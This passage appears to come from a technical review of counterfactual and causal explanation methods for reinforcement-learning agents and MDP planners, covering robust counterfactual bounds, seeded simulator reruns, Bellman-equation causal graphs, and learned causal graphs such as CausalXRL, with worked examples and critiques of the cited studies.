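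A doctor could check those cases against the full records. In one, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had learned that patients usually go home when treatment stops and their other vital signs are normal. So an incorrect counterfactual can still help a developer if someone investigates it instead of treating it as a finding about the patient.

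*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) uses the Gumbel-max SCM to look for a better sequence of actions that differs from the real one in at most k places. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. For each state and each number of changes left, it compares keeping the original action with changing it. This finds the best plan without trying every sequence.

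They applied the method to records of 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was the theme of each weekly session. Changing up to three session themes usually improved the predicted outcome only slightly, but for a fifth of the patients it improved by more than 3%. For one patient, the predicted improvement was 9.5%. The explanations suggested replacing some sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming more active, especially around the time the patient's depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible.

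These explanations cover how a course of treatment turned out and which actions might have changed the outcome, but not why the therapist chose those themes. Tsirtsis and colleagues also acknowledge that the usefulness of the explanations "crucially depends" on the SCM they chose.

### Bounds over every compatible model

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026; preprint 2025) calculates the range of answers across all compatible SCMs. It starts from a general form of the antibiotics table, in which each possible value of the noise corresponds to a complete list of results, with one next state for every combination of state and action. The antibiotics example needs only four lists, one for each row of patients, but an MDP with 10 states and 4 actions needs 10⁴⁰.

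Each compatible SCM assigns probabilities to these lists so that the totals match the MDP. The limits on a counterfactual probability are the smallest and largest values that any such assignment can produce. A computer could not search 10⁴⁰ lists, but Lally and colleagues prove that the limits have simple formulas. If p is the probability of what actually happened and q is the ordinary probability of some result under a different action, then

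lower limit = max(0, (p + q − 1) / p)

upper limit = min(1, q / p)

For the antibiotics, p is the 40% chance that a fails and q is the 70% chance that b works. The lower limit is 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%. The upper limit is 100%, because 0.7 / 0.4 is more than 1.

Under these formulas, the range depends heavily on how surprising the event was. If a failed 95% of the time, its failure would give little information about this patient, and the chance that b would have worked would be between 68% and 74%. If a failed only 5% of the time, the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%. This is awkward because people tend to want explanations for surprising events.

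The uncertainty also accumulates over a long episode, so Lally and colleagues narrow the ranges with two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability. The other, which they call counterfactual monotonicity, has two parts:

- The outcome that occurred can't be less likely under the alternative action than its ordinary probability there.
- An outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't be more likely than its ordinary probability there.

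They introduce monotonicity because Gumbel-max models can shift probabilities for no obvious reason. In one of their examples, a system had probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% of moving to states 0, 1 and 2, and it moved to state 1. From a different starting point, it would ordinarily move to state 0 with probability 40% and state 2 with probability 60%. The observed move to state 1 seems to favour neither, but the Gumbel-max model changes the counterfactual probabilities to 35% and 65%. With both assumptions, they stay at exactly 40% and 60%.

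For the antibiotics, the assumptions reduce the range to between 25% and 70%. The upper limit falls because antibiotic a could have cured the patient and didn't, so under monotonicity a cure with b can't be more likely than usual. Stability would reduce the range to a single value, 25%, if it applied to every patient, as in Oberst and Sontag. Lally and colleagues apply it only to the event that occurred, the failure of a, so some patients can still be in the "only a works" group.

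Monotonicity excludes the right-hand column of the table, where a fails only against infections that b cures. Lally and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that counterfactuals should not contradict the evidence from the real episode. But if the two drugs work against different strains, a's failure is evidence in favour of b. An expert who thinks this is possible can drop the assumption and use the wider range.

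### A plan for the worst case

The program calculates a range for every possible transition at each step of the observed episode. Together these form an interval MDP, in which each transition has a lower and an upper probability. The program then works backwards through the episode to find the policy with the best guaranteed result:

V(s, t) = max over actions a of min over allowed P of [R(s, a) + average of V(s′, t + 1) under P]

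V is the guaranteed expected reward from state s at time t onwards, R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and P is any set of transition probabilities within the ranges. If the MDP and the assumptions are correct, the policy's expected reward under the true SCM is at least the guaranteed value.

Lally and colleagues tested the method on two navigation games (GridWorld and Frozen Lake), a sepsis simulator and an aircraft-control task. In GridWorld, the setting p controls how predictable the moves are. Each pair of rewards or times in the table lists their method first and Gumbel-max second. The widths are averages, and a width of 1 would mean a range from 0% to 100%.

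| Task | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst-case reward | Seconds to build the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, p = 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 / 304 | 0.26 / 56.1 |
| GridWorld, p = 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 / −230 | 0.34 / 54.5 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 / −85 | 688 / 2,940 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 / 3 | 0.40 / 100 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 / −221 | 7.0 / 74.3 |

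The assumptions narrow the ranges only a little, so most of the precision comes from the MDP itself. The method is also 4 to 251 times faster than Gumbel-max, because it uses formulas instead of thousands of random samples.

The robust policy's worst-case rewards are less impressive than they look, because it maximises exactly this quantity and no other policy could beat it. The comparison shows how much reward someone could lose by trusting Gumbel-max if it is wrong, but not how often it is wrong. When Lally and colleagues sampled 200 models from within the ranges, the results were more mixed. For a sepsis patient whose treatment had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average than the robust one, though neither reliably improved on what had happened.

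Both methods correctly estimated the average reward of a new policy in GridWorld. But every compatible SCM gives the same average, as in the antibiotics example, so we can't use this test to check whether the answers about individual episodes are right.

### Uncertain probabilities and the fewest changes

So far, we have assumed that the MDP's probabilities are known exactly. A later paper from the same group, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), estimates them from data and accounts for the resulting uncertainty in its counterfactual answers.

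Even a little extra uncertainty can widen the range. Suppose a fails between 35% and 45% of the time and b works between 65% and 75% of the time. If the true figures are 35% and 65%, a and b could work for the same patients, so b would never have worked where a failed. The range for the probability that b would have worked where a failed therefore grows from 25%–100% to 0%–100%. Assuming stability and monotonicity narrows it to 0%–75%.

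The program calculates a confidence interval for each transition probability. If the intervals contain the true MDP with 90% confidence, the counterfactual ranges are correct with at least 90% confidence, as long as the causal assumptions hold. The program then searches for the smallest number of action changes that would guarantee a chosen expected reward. Like the method of Tsirtsis and colleagues, it keeps count of the changes, but it plans for the worst case.

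In one GridWorld episode, the agent walks into a fire. If only one action can be changed, the counterfactual policy changes the second move so that the agent turns back towards the start. Most of the alternative paths then avoid the fire, but none reaches the goal. If two actions can be changed, the policy changes the move that led into the fire, and over 60% of the paths reach the goal, even under an unfavourable model. So the answer to which actions caused the failure depends on whether success means avoiding the fire or reaching the goal.

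Lally and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 100,000 simulated paths per task and then tested the resulting policies against the worst case under the true probabilities. In Frozen Lake, their policy scored 34.6, almost the same as one calculated from the true probabilities (34.7), while the Gumbel-max policy scored −4.8. Gumbel-max also tended to underestimate how many changes were needed to guarantee a given reward. If the Gumbel-max SCM were the true one, however, fewer changes would be enough, and the robust plan would be overcautious.

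The method needs a lot of data, a known list of possible transitions, a finite set of states and no hidden confounders. A simulator can easily provide enough data, but a therapy study with 73 patients can't.

### Reusing the random seed

A developer with a simulator could try the simpler method of rerunning an episode with the same random seed and a different action. The seed is the starting number that determines the entire sequence of random numbers the simulator's generator produces, so reusing it seems to hold chance fixed, as a counterfactual requires.

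The result depends on how someone wrote the code. Suppose the program draws a number u between 0 and 1, and a works if u is below 0.6. If a failed, u was at least 0.6. Here are three ways to program b, each of which makes it work 70% of the time:

- b works if u is below 0.7. Among the seeds for which a fails, b works for 25%.
- b works if u is at least 0.3. It then works for every seed for which a fails.
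- b uses a separate random number. It works for 70% of the seeds for which a fails.

A programmer could choose any of these without thinking of the choice as a claim about antibiotics. Reusing the seed to compute a counterfactual means adopting whichever SCM the code implements.

It may not even do that consistently. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of adding a vaccine with no effect to a simulated epidemic. The program draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. Every later event then gets a different number from the sequence, so people's contacts and recovery times change even though the vaccine did nothing. Similarly, if a lane change used one extra random number in a driving simulator, another driver might brake differently a few seconds later, and the braking would look like an effect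 of the lane change.

Buffalo and colleagues solve this by calculating each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3". The same event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever else has changed. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) similarly matches numbers by person, decision and time step.

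Once the numbers are matched, the two runs follow a single SCM. In a video game, that SCM is the real one because the game's code determines what happens, so a matched rerun gives the true counterfactual. For a patient or a car on a real road, the SCM is one guess among many, even if all the simulator's probabilities are correct.

Shared random numbers are still useful for estimating averages. If b works whenever u is below 0.7, a pair of runs with the same u differs 10% of the time, and the variance of the difference is 0.09. With separate random numbers the variance is 0.45, so the developer would need five times as many pairs for the same precision. Both methods give the correct average difference, with b working 10 percentage points more often.

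### When a wide range is useful

Some questions can be answered without a counterfactual. If the family wants to know whether the doctor made a reasonable choice, the relevant facts are the 60% and 70% success rates at the time, the side effects and the cost. Treatment a failed after the decision, so its failure could not have informed it.

The range of 25% to 100% shows which claims the evidence supports about whether b would have saved this patient. Suppose a court awards compensation if b would more likely than not have worked. A fresh set of rollouts gives 70%, which supports the family's case, while a Gumbel-max model gives 25%, which supports the doctor's. Because the range covers both sides of 50%, the court can't decide the case from the success rates alone, and an expert who gives a single figure is relying on a further assumption.

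Even a wide range can settle a question if it lies on one side of the threshold. If b worked 95% of the time, there would be at least an 87.5% chance that it would have worked for this patient. In the lane-change example, the probability that the car would have changed lanes without the braking is between 0% and 50%. We can therefore tell the passenger that the car was at least as likely to have stayed in its lane as to have changed, without choosing between the SCMs.

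A wide range can also show what to measure next. A laboratory test for the strain of bacteria, together with success rates for each strain, could distinguish patients whom b would help from those whom neither drug would help. More records of the same kind would only make the estimates of 60% and 70% more precise.

Worst-case plans need more careful wording. In the less predictable version of GridWorld, the robust policy often repeated the agent's original actions because no change was guaranteed to help. A user could easily conclude that nothing would have helped, even though some compatible models contain a much better outcome.

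## Getting the graph from the algorithm or from data

Many of these methods avoid causal graphs partly because an expert would have to draw them. People who prefer to keep the graph reply that it can come from the algorithm or from data. A planner's equations already show which quantities depend on which others. When a trained network chooses the actions, a program can try to infer the causal links from records of the agent's behaviour.

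### A graph of the planner's calculation

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, build an SCM of the calculation that solves an MDP. The main equation is the Bellman equation, which gives the value V of a state s, the total future reward that the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

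T is the probability that action a leads to state s′, R is the reward for that step, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The planner chooses the action with the largest sum. The arrows therefore run from probabilities, rewards and later values to V(s) and the action, and drawing them requires no knowledge of traffic or StarCraft.

An explanation can include four kinds of cause: features of the current state, rewards, transition probabilities, and the values of future states. According to Nashed and colleagues, action influence models cover only the first two.

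Suppose a car is waiting behind a stopped truck. Passing the truck would succeed 90% of the time, for a reward of 10, and end in an emergency stop 10% of the time, for a reward of −100. Passing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 and waiting is worth 0, so the car waits. If the reward for an emergency stop were −50, passing would be worth 4 and the car would pass, so the size of the penalty is a cause of the waiting. If the chance of an emergency stop were 5%, passing would be worth 4.5, so the probability is a cause too. Both explanations are mechanistic, even the one about reward, because both numbers were used in the calculation that produced the action.

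Sometimes no single change would alter the action. Suppose the policy is to wait if a vehicle is approaching or the line on the road is solid, and both are true. Removing either one leaves the car waiting, so a test that changes one feature at a time would find no cause at all. Nashed and colleagues use a definition by Halpern and Pearl that allows other variables to change first. Once the line is broken instead of solid, the approaching vehicle makes the difference, so it counts as a cause. Its responsibility is

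1 / (1 + number of other variables that had to change)

which is 1/2 here. A feature that makes the difference on its own scores 1.

### Loops and shortcuts

The Bellman equation can create loops in the graph. If a car can drive from one street to another and back, the value of each street depends on the value of the other. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues prove in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), a longer version of the work, that the loops disappear if the planner looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. The program then makes a separate copy of each state for each step. If the planner has no such limit, the program stops the calculation after a chosen number of steps and deletes any arrows that still form loops, so the result is approximate.

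The arrows in this graph run from later states back to the present choice, because the planner computes what to do now from what could happen later. In a graph of traffic, the arrows point forward in time.

An exact search for causes is usually too slow, since it tries every subset of the variables. Twenty variables have over a million subsets, and each variable can take several values. Nashed and colleagues offer several shortcuts:

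- Limit how many other variables may change, which drops the causes with the least responsibility.
- Vary a general rule instead of every number it produces. If a robot has the same chance of slipping everywhere on a grid, the program can change that one probability. This often keeps the answer exact.
- Let the value of a future state stand in for everything that could happen after it. This is fast but approximate, because a value set by hand no longer follows from the rewards and probabilities.

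This graph has no hidden causes, because the whole calculation is known. Someone still has to decide which quantities can count as causes. For example, Nashed and colleagues treat the discount γ as a fixed background condition, so no explanation will mention it. The planner's model of the road may also be wrong. If it puts the chance of an emergency stop at 10% when the true chance is 1%, an explanation that cites 10% correctly describes how the planner reached its decision but misstates the actual risk, which is useful for a developer to know.

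In the 2023 study, 189 people watched simulated driving and ranked explanations of each action, all in the form "The car did this because of that". Causal explanations that cited state features or future values tied for first place. Explanations from an older, non-causal method that cites state features came next, followed by causal explanations about rewards and probabilities, and then non-causal explanations about those two. People therefore preferred the causal version wherever the study included both, but the kind of reason also mattered, since they ranked non-causal explanations about the current state above causal ones about rewards. The study measured which explanations people liked and did not test whether the explanations helped them predict what the car would do.

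### When the agent is a neural network

The approach requires an agent that solves an explicit MDP. A policy trained by trial and error usually has no table of probabilities or rewards to inspect. The 2025 version includes an algorithm, MeanRESP, that also works on neural networks, but its explanations for them can refer only to the network's inputs.

A network's design can also fix part of a graph. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) add layers to a trained policy so that its input can affect the output only through named concepts, such as "climb" and "dive" for an aircraft following another. The graph therefore has no arrow that bypasses the concepts. Training penalises the network if an absent concept would affect the output.

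The method requires someone to label the concepts in the training data. Its explanations also describe the new layers, which learn to copy expert actions, rather than how the original policy chooses actions. Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to how concepts affect the output within their own network.

### Finding arrows in the agent's experience

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing learn a causal graph of the environment from a list of state and action variables and a record of the agent's steps. Since causes come before effects, every arrow must run from the present state or action to the next state or to an outcome such as a crash. The program only has to determine which of these arrows exist.

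The program draws an arrow from variable u to variable v if u still helps to predict v when all the other present variables are known. For example, in a simplified StarCraft II task called Build-Marine, the agent builds more supply depots as the game goes on, so the clock and the number of depots rise together. But once we know the current number of depots and what the agent is building, the clock doesn't help to predict the next number, so the program draws no arrow from the clock to the depots. A version without this step gave the clock a weight of about 0.78 out of 1 when the agent built depots, as if the passing of time produced them.

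The program then trains a small neural network for each variable to predict its next value from its direct causes. Each network weights the causes according to the action, and an explanation includes only the causes with large weights. This turns one general graph into a separate graph for each action, as in an action influence model, but the method also works for continuous actions such as engine thrust.

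To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps with the learned model and the agent's policy. It links copies of the graph, one for each step, and follows the arrows from what the action changes to the reward. In one Build-Marine example, the agent builds supply depots, and their number rises from 7 to 11. Over the next steps, the number of barracks rises from 1 to 6 and marines from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6. A shorter version of the explanation mentions only the marines.

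This chain includes the arrow from supply depots to barracks, which Madumal and colleagues' hand-drawn graph left out. But the learned graph has no arrow from workers to money, even though workers gather the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent rarely tried building more workers, so the effect did not show up in the data.

They interpret a similar gap differently in LunarLander, where the program found no causes for whether the spacecraft comes to rest. They take this as a sign that coming to rest is not important in the agent's policy. But the data may have been too uniform to show what brings the spacecraft to rest, even if coming to rest was important in the policy.

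### How far the learned arrows can be trusted

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy in an artificial environment with five state variables and four actions, where some variables rise together without affecting each other. The program recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for relying on the weights alone.

By the environment's equations, 26 of the 100 possible arrows (five present variables × five next ones × four actions) are real. If the measure behind these figures counts every possible arrow, a program that never drew one would score 74%. The result is still very good, but the environment satisfies the method's assumptions, which a real task may not.

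Yu and colleagues prove that their rule finds the right arrows under two main assumptions. The first is that the next values of different variables arise independently, given the present state and action. This can fail if each step lasts several seconds, because a building could finish and produce a unit within one step, and the rule would miss the link between them. The second is faithfulness, which means that two variables look unrelated only when the graph separates them, not by coincidence.

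Faithfulness fails in the example of the driver whose brake lights always come on with the brakes. Once we know that the lights are on, also knowing that the driver braked doesn't help us predict whether the car will slow down, and vice versa. The program would therefore draw no arrow from either one to the car's slowing, although braking causes it. A next-state model without a graph would still use at least one of the two.

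The graph also depends on the choice of variables. Yu and colleagues reduced the hundreds of variables in Build-Marine's original interface to six. If they left out a confounder, the program could draw a false arrow.

The learned model is accurate enough to help train the agent. The program uses simulated experience from the model to improve the policy. In four tasks, agents trained this way performed almost as well as agents whose models use every variable to predict every other. Compared with agents without a model, the agents trained with the learned model learned faster in CartPole and one version of LunarLander, and reached higher rewards in Build-Marine.

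Yu and colleagues argue that using the same causal model for training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This is partly convincing, because the model shaped what the agent learned. But the policy is a separate neural network, and the causal model doesn't show which inputs that network responds to.

### CausalXRL: potential outcomes assembled into a graph

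Zhang and colleagues think that attaching arrows to actions, as action influence models do, is a mistake in games where many units act at once. Each type of unit can do only a few things. Whenever attacking units are destroying the enemy's base, the graph would have an arrow from those units to the base, which adds little to what viewers can already see. CausalXRL instead looks for relationships between broader quantities, to show a player's strategy.

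CausalXRL's main test is MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16 × 16 grid. The game represents each square with 27 numbers, so each moment takes 6,912. CausalXRL reduces these to counts, such as the number of blue Ranged units (which shoot from a distance) or red Heavy units (which are strong at close range). It keeps only the moments when a count changes.

For each pair of counts, the program treats one as a treatment and the next change in the other as the outcome. It fits a model called BART, which adds up many small decision trees and also estimates its own uncertainty. The effect is the difference between two potential outcomes:

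effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

Here f is the predicted change, x contains the other counts and the time in the game, 0 is the average value of the treatment, and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The program draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects lie on the same side of zero. A global graph covers all the recorded games together, while a local model covers one moment and labels each arrow with the size of the effect.

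Potential outcomes and graphs are therefore compatible. The potential-outcome models determine whether each arrow exists, and the graph joins the arrows into chains. In one local model, blue barracks increase blue Ranged units, which reduce red Heavy units. This chain gives a reason for building the barracks, and in the game a new Ranged unit later destroyed a red Heavy.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the features include every relevant confounder. This is doubtful in MicroRTS, because the agent sees the whole map and the graph contains only counts. If red units have reached the blue base, the agent may build more defenders, and red units are also more likely to die there. The red units' position would then account for part of the defenders' apparent effect. The published formula also leaves out the current value of the outcome, even though a player with many Heavy units has more of them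 to lose.

### Speed, prediction and eight experts

Zhang and colleagues say their method needs time proportional to n² in the worst case, where n is the number of features. For 14 features, it fits a separate BART model for each of the 182 ordered pairs. General methods based on independence tests can take n^(k+2) steps, where k is the largest number of neighbours of any feature. With 14 features and k = 3, that is about 538,000 steps.

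However, n² is the number of models, and each model takes longer to fit as features and records are added. Also, the comparison is with general methods that test each pair under many conditions. Yu and colleagues use time order to test each pair only once, so their number of tests also grows with n².

The table shows how often each method predicted the agent's action in four tasks, and how many seconds CausalXRL and two general methods, PC and FCI, took to build a graph.

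| Task | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Seconds: PC / FCI / CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 / 0.8 / 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 / 5.1 / 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 / 8.7 / 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 / 7.4 / 0.5 |

CausalXRL is clearly fast. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for the graph, because BART combines many trees and would probably beat a single decision tree even without the graph. A BART model that used all the features would have been a fairer comparison. The test also included only the moments when the local graph had an arrow into the action, so it left out the cases the graph couldn't explain.

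Eight experienced strategy-game players then tried CausalXRL on MicroRTS. With the local models, they answered all eight prediction questions correctly. They answered four of eight correctly without the local models, when they could look at earlier moments and at SHAP values, which score how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Their average ratings of the local models on understanding, satisfaction and trust ranged from 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5.

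Zhang and colleagues call this study exploratory, and its questions may have favoured the graph. One question was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units. Participants could almost read the answer off a diagram with arrows out of "red Heavy".

One expert was confused by a loop in which blue Heavy and blue Ranged units each reduced the other. The loop seemed contradictory until the experimenter explained that the agent was trading one type off against the other. It is consistent if each arrow runs from a current count to a change a moment later, but the diagram doesn't show time.

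Those two arrows are also among the least certain. Both disappeared when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold for the global graph from 95% to 99%. Raising it from 90% to the usual 95% had already removed two others, from red barracks to red Heavy units and from the blue base to blue workers. Those two are real under the rules of the game, since barracks produce Heavy units and bases produce workers. The base arrow may have disappeared because a player nearly always has one base, so the data can't show what happens with none or two.

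Zhang and colleagues propose that several experts choose the features by making suggestions separately, debating their disagreements using clips from the game, and then voting. This is easier than drawing the arrows of a causal graph, but no explanation can include a cause that the experts leave off the list.

### The world, the policy or both

Suppose a player needs barracks to train Heavy units. One policy trains a Heavy unit in 80% of the turns in which it has barracks, and another always trains Ranged units instead. If we leave out the actions and look only at the counts, having barracks adds an average of 0.8 Heavy units per turn under the first policy and none under the second. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from barracks to Heavy units only under the first policy, even though the rules are the same.

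CausalXRL's strategy graphs are of this kind, so they describe the game and the players' policies together. Zhang and colleagues call them surrogates for the policy's behaviour and don't claim the graphs show the network's internal reasoning. In the four prediction tasks, the graph also includes the action, and the arrows into the action describe only the policy.

Yu and colleagues' graph includes the action as an input, so its arrows are meant to describe only the environment. They prove that the arrows do not depend on the policy if their assumptions hold. Barracks should therefore have an arrow to Heavy units whichever policy produced the data, because an order to train a Heavy works only with barracks. But the second policy never gives that order, so the program would miss the arrow unless it had more varied data. In CausalXRL, the arrow would still be absent after more games with the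 second policy, which is correct as a description of that policy's games.

The chains that Yu and colleagues build depend on the policy, because it chooses the later actions. A chain shows what the agent's action leads to if the agent keeps following its policy, so it is a teleological explanation. Only the graph of Nashed and colleagues describes how the agent arrived at its choice, and it does so for planners whose calculations can already be inspected.

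With a simulator, a developer can test a learned arrow directly. Adding barracks to a paused game and letting the agent play on measures the combined effect of the rules and the policy. Also fixing the agent's next orders isolates the effect of the rules. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar for the arrow from blue Heavy to red Heavy units. They simulated a game in which the agent built more Heavy units, and one of these destroyed a red Heavy. But in the original game, a Ranged unit killed a red Heavy, so this pair of games doesn't show that the extra Heavy units made a difference. Comparing many pairs of runs, with and without the extra units, would show whether they do.
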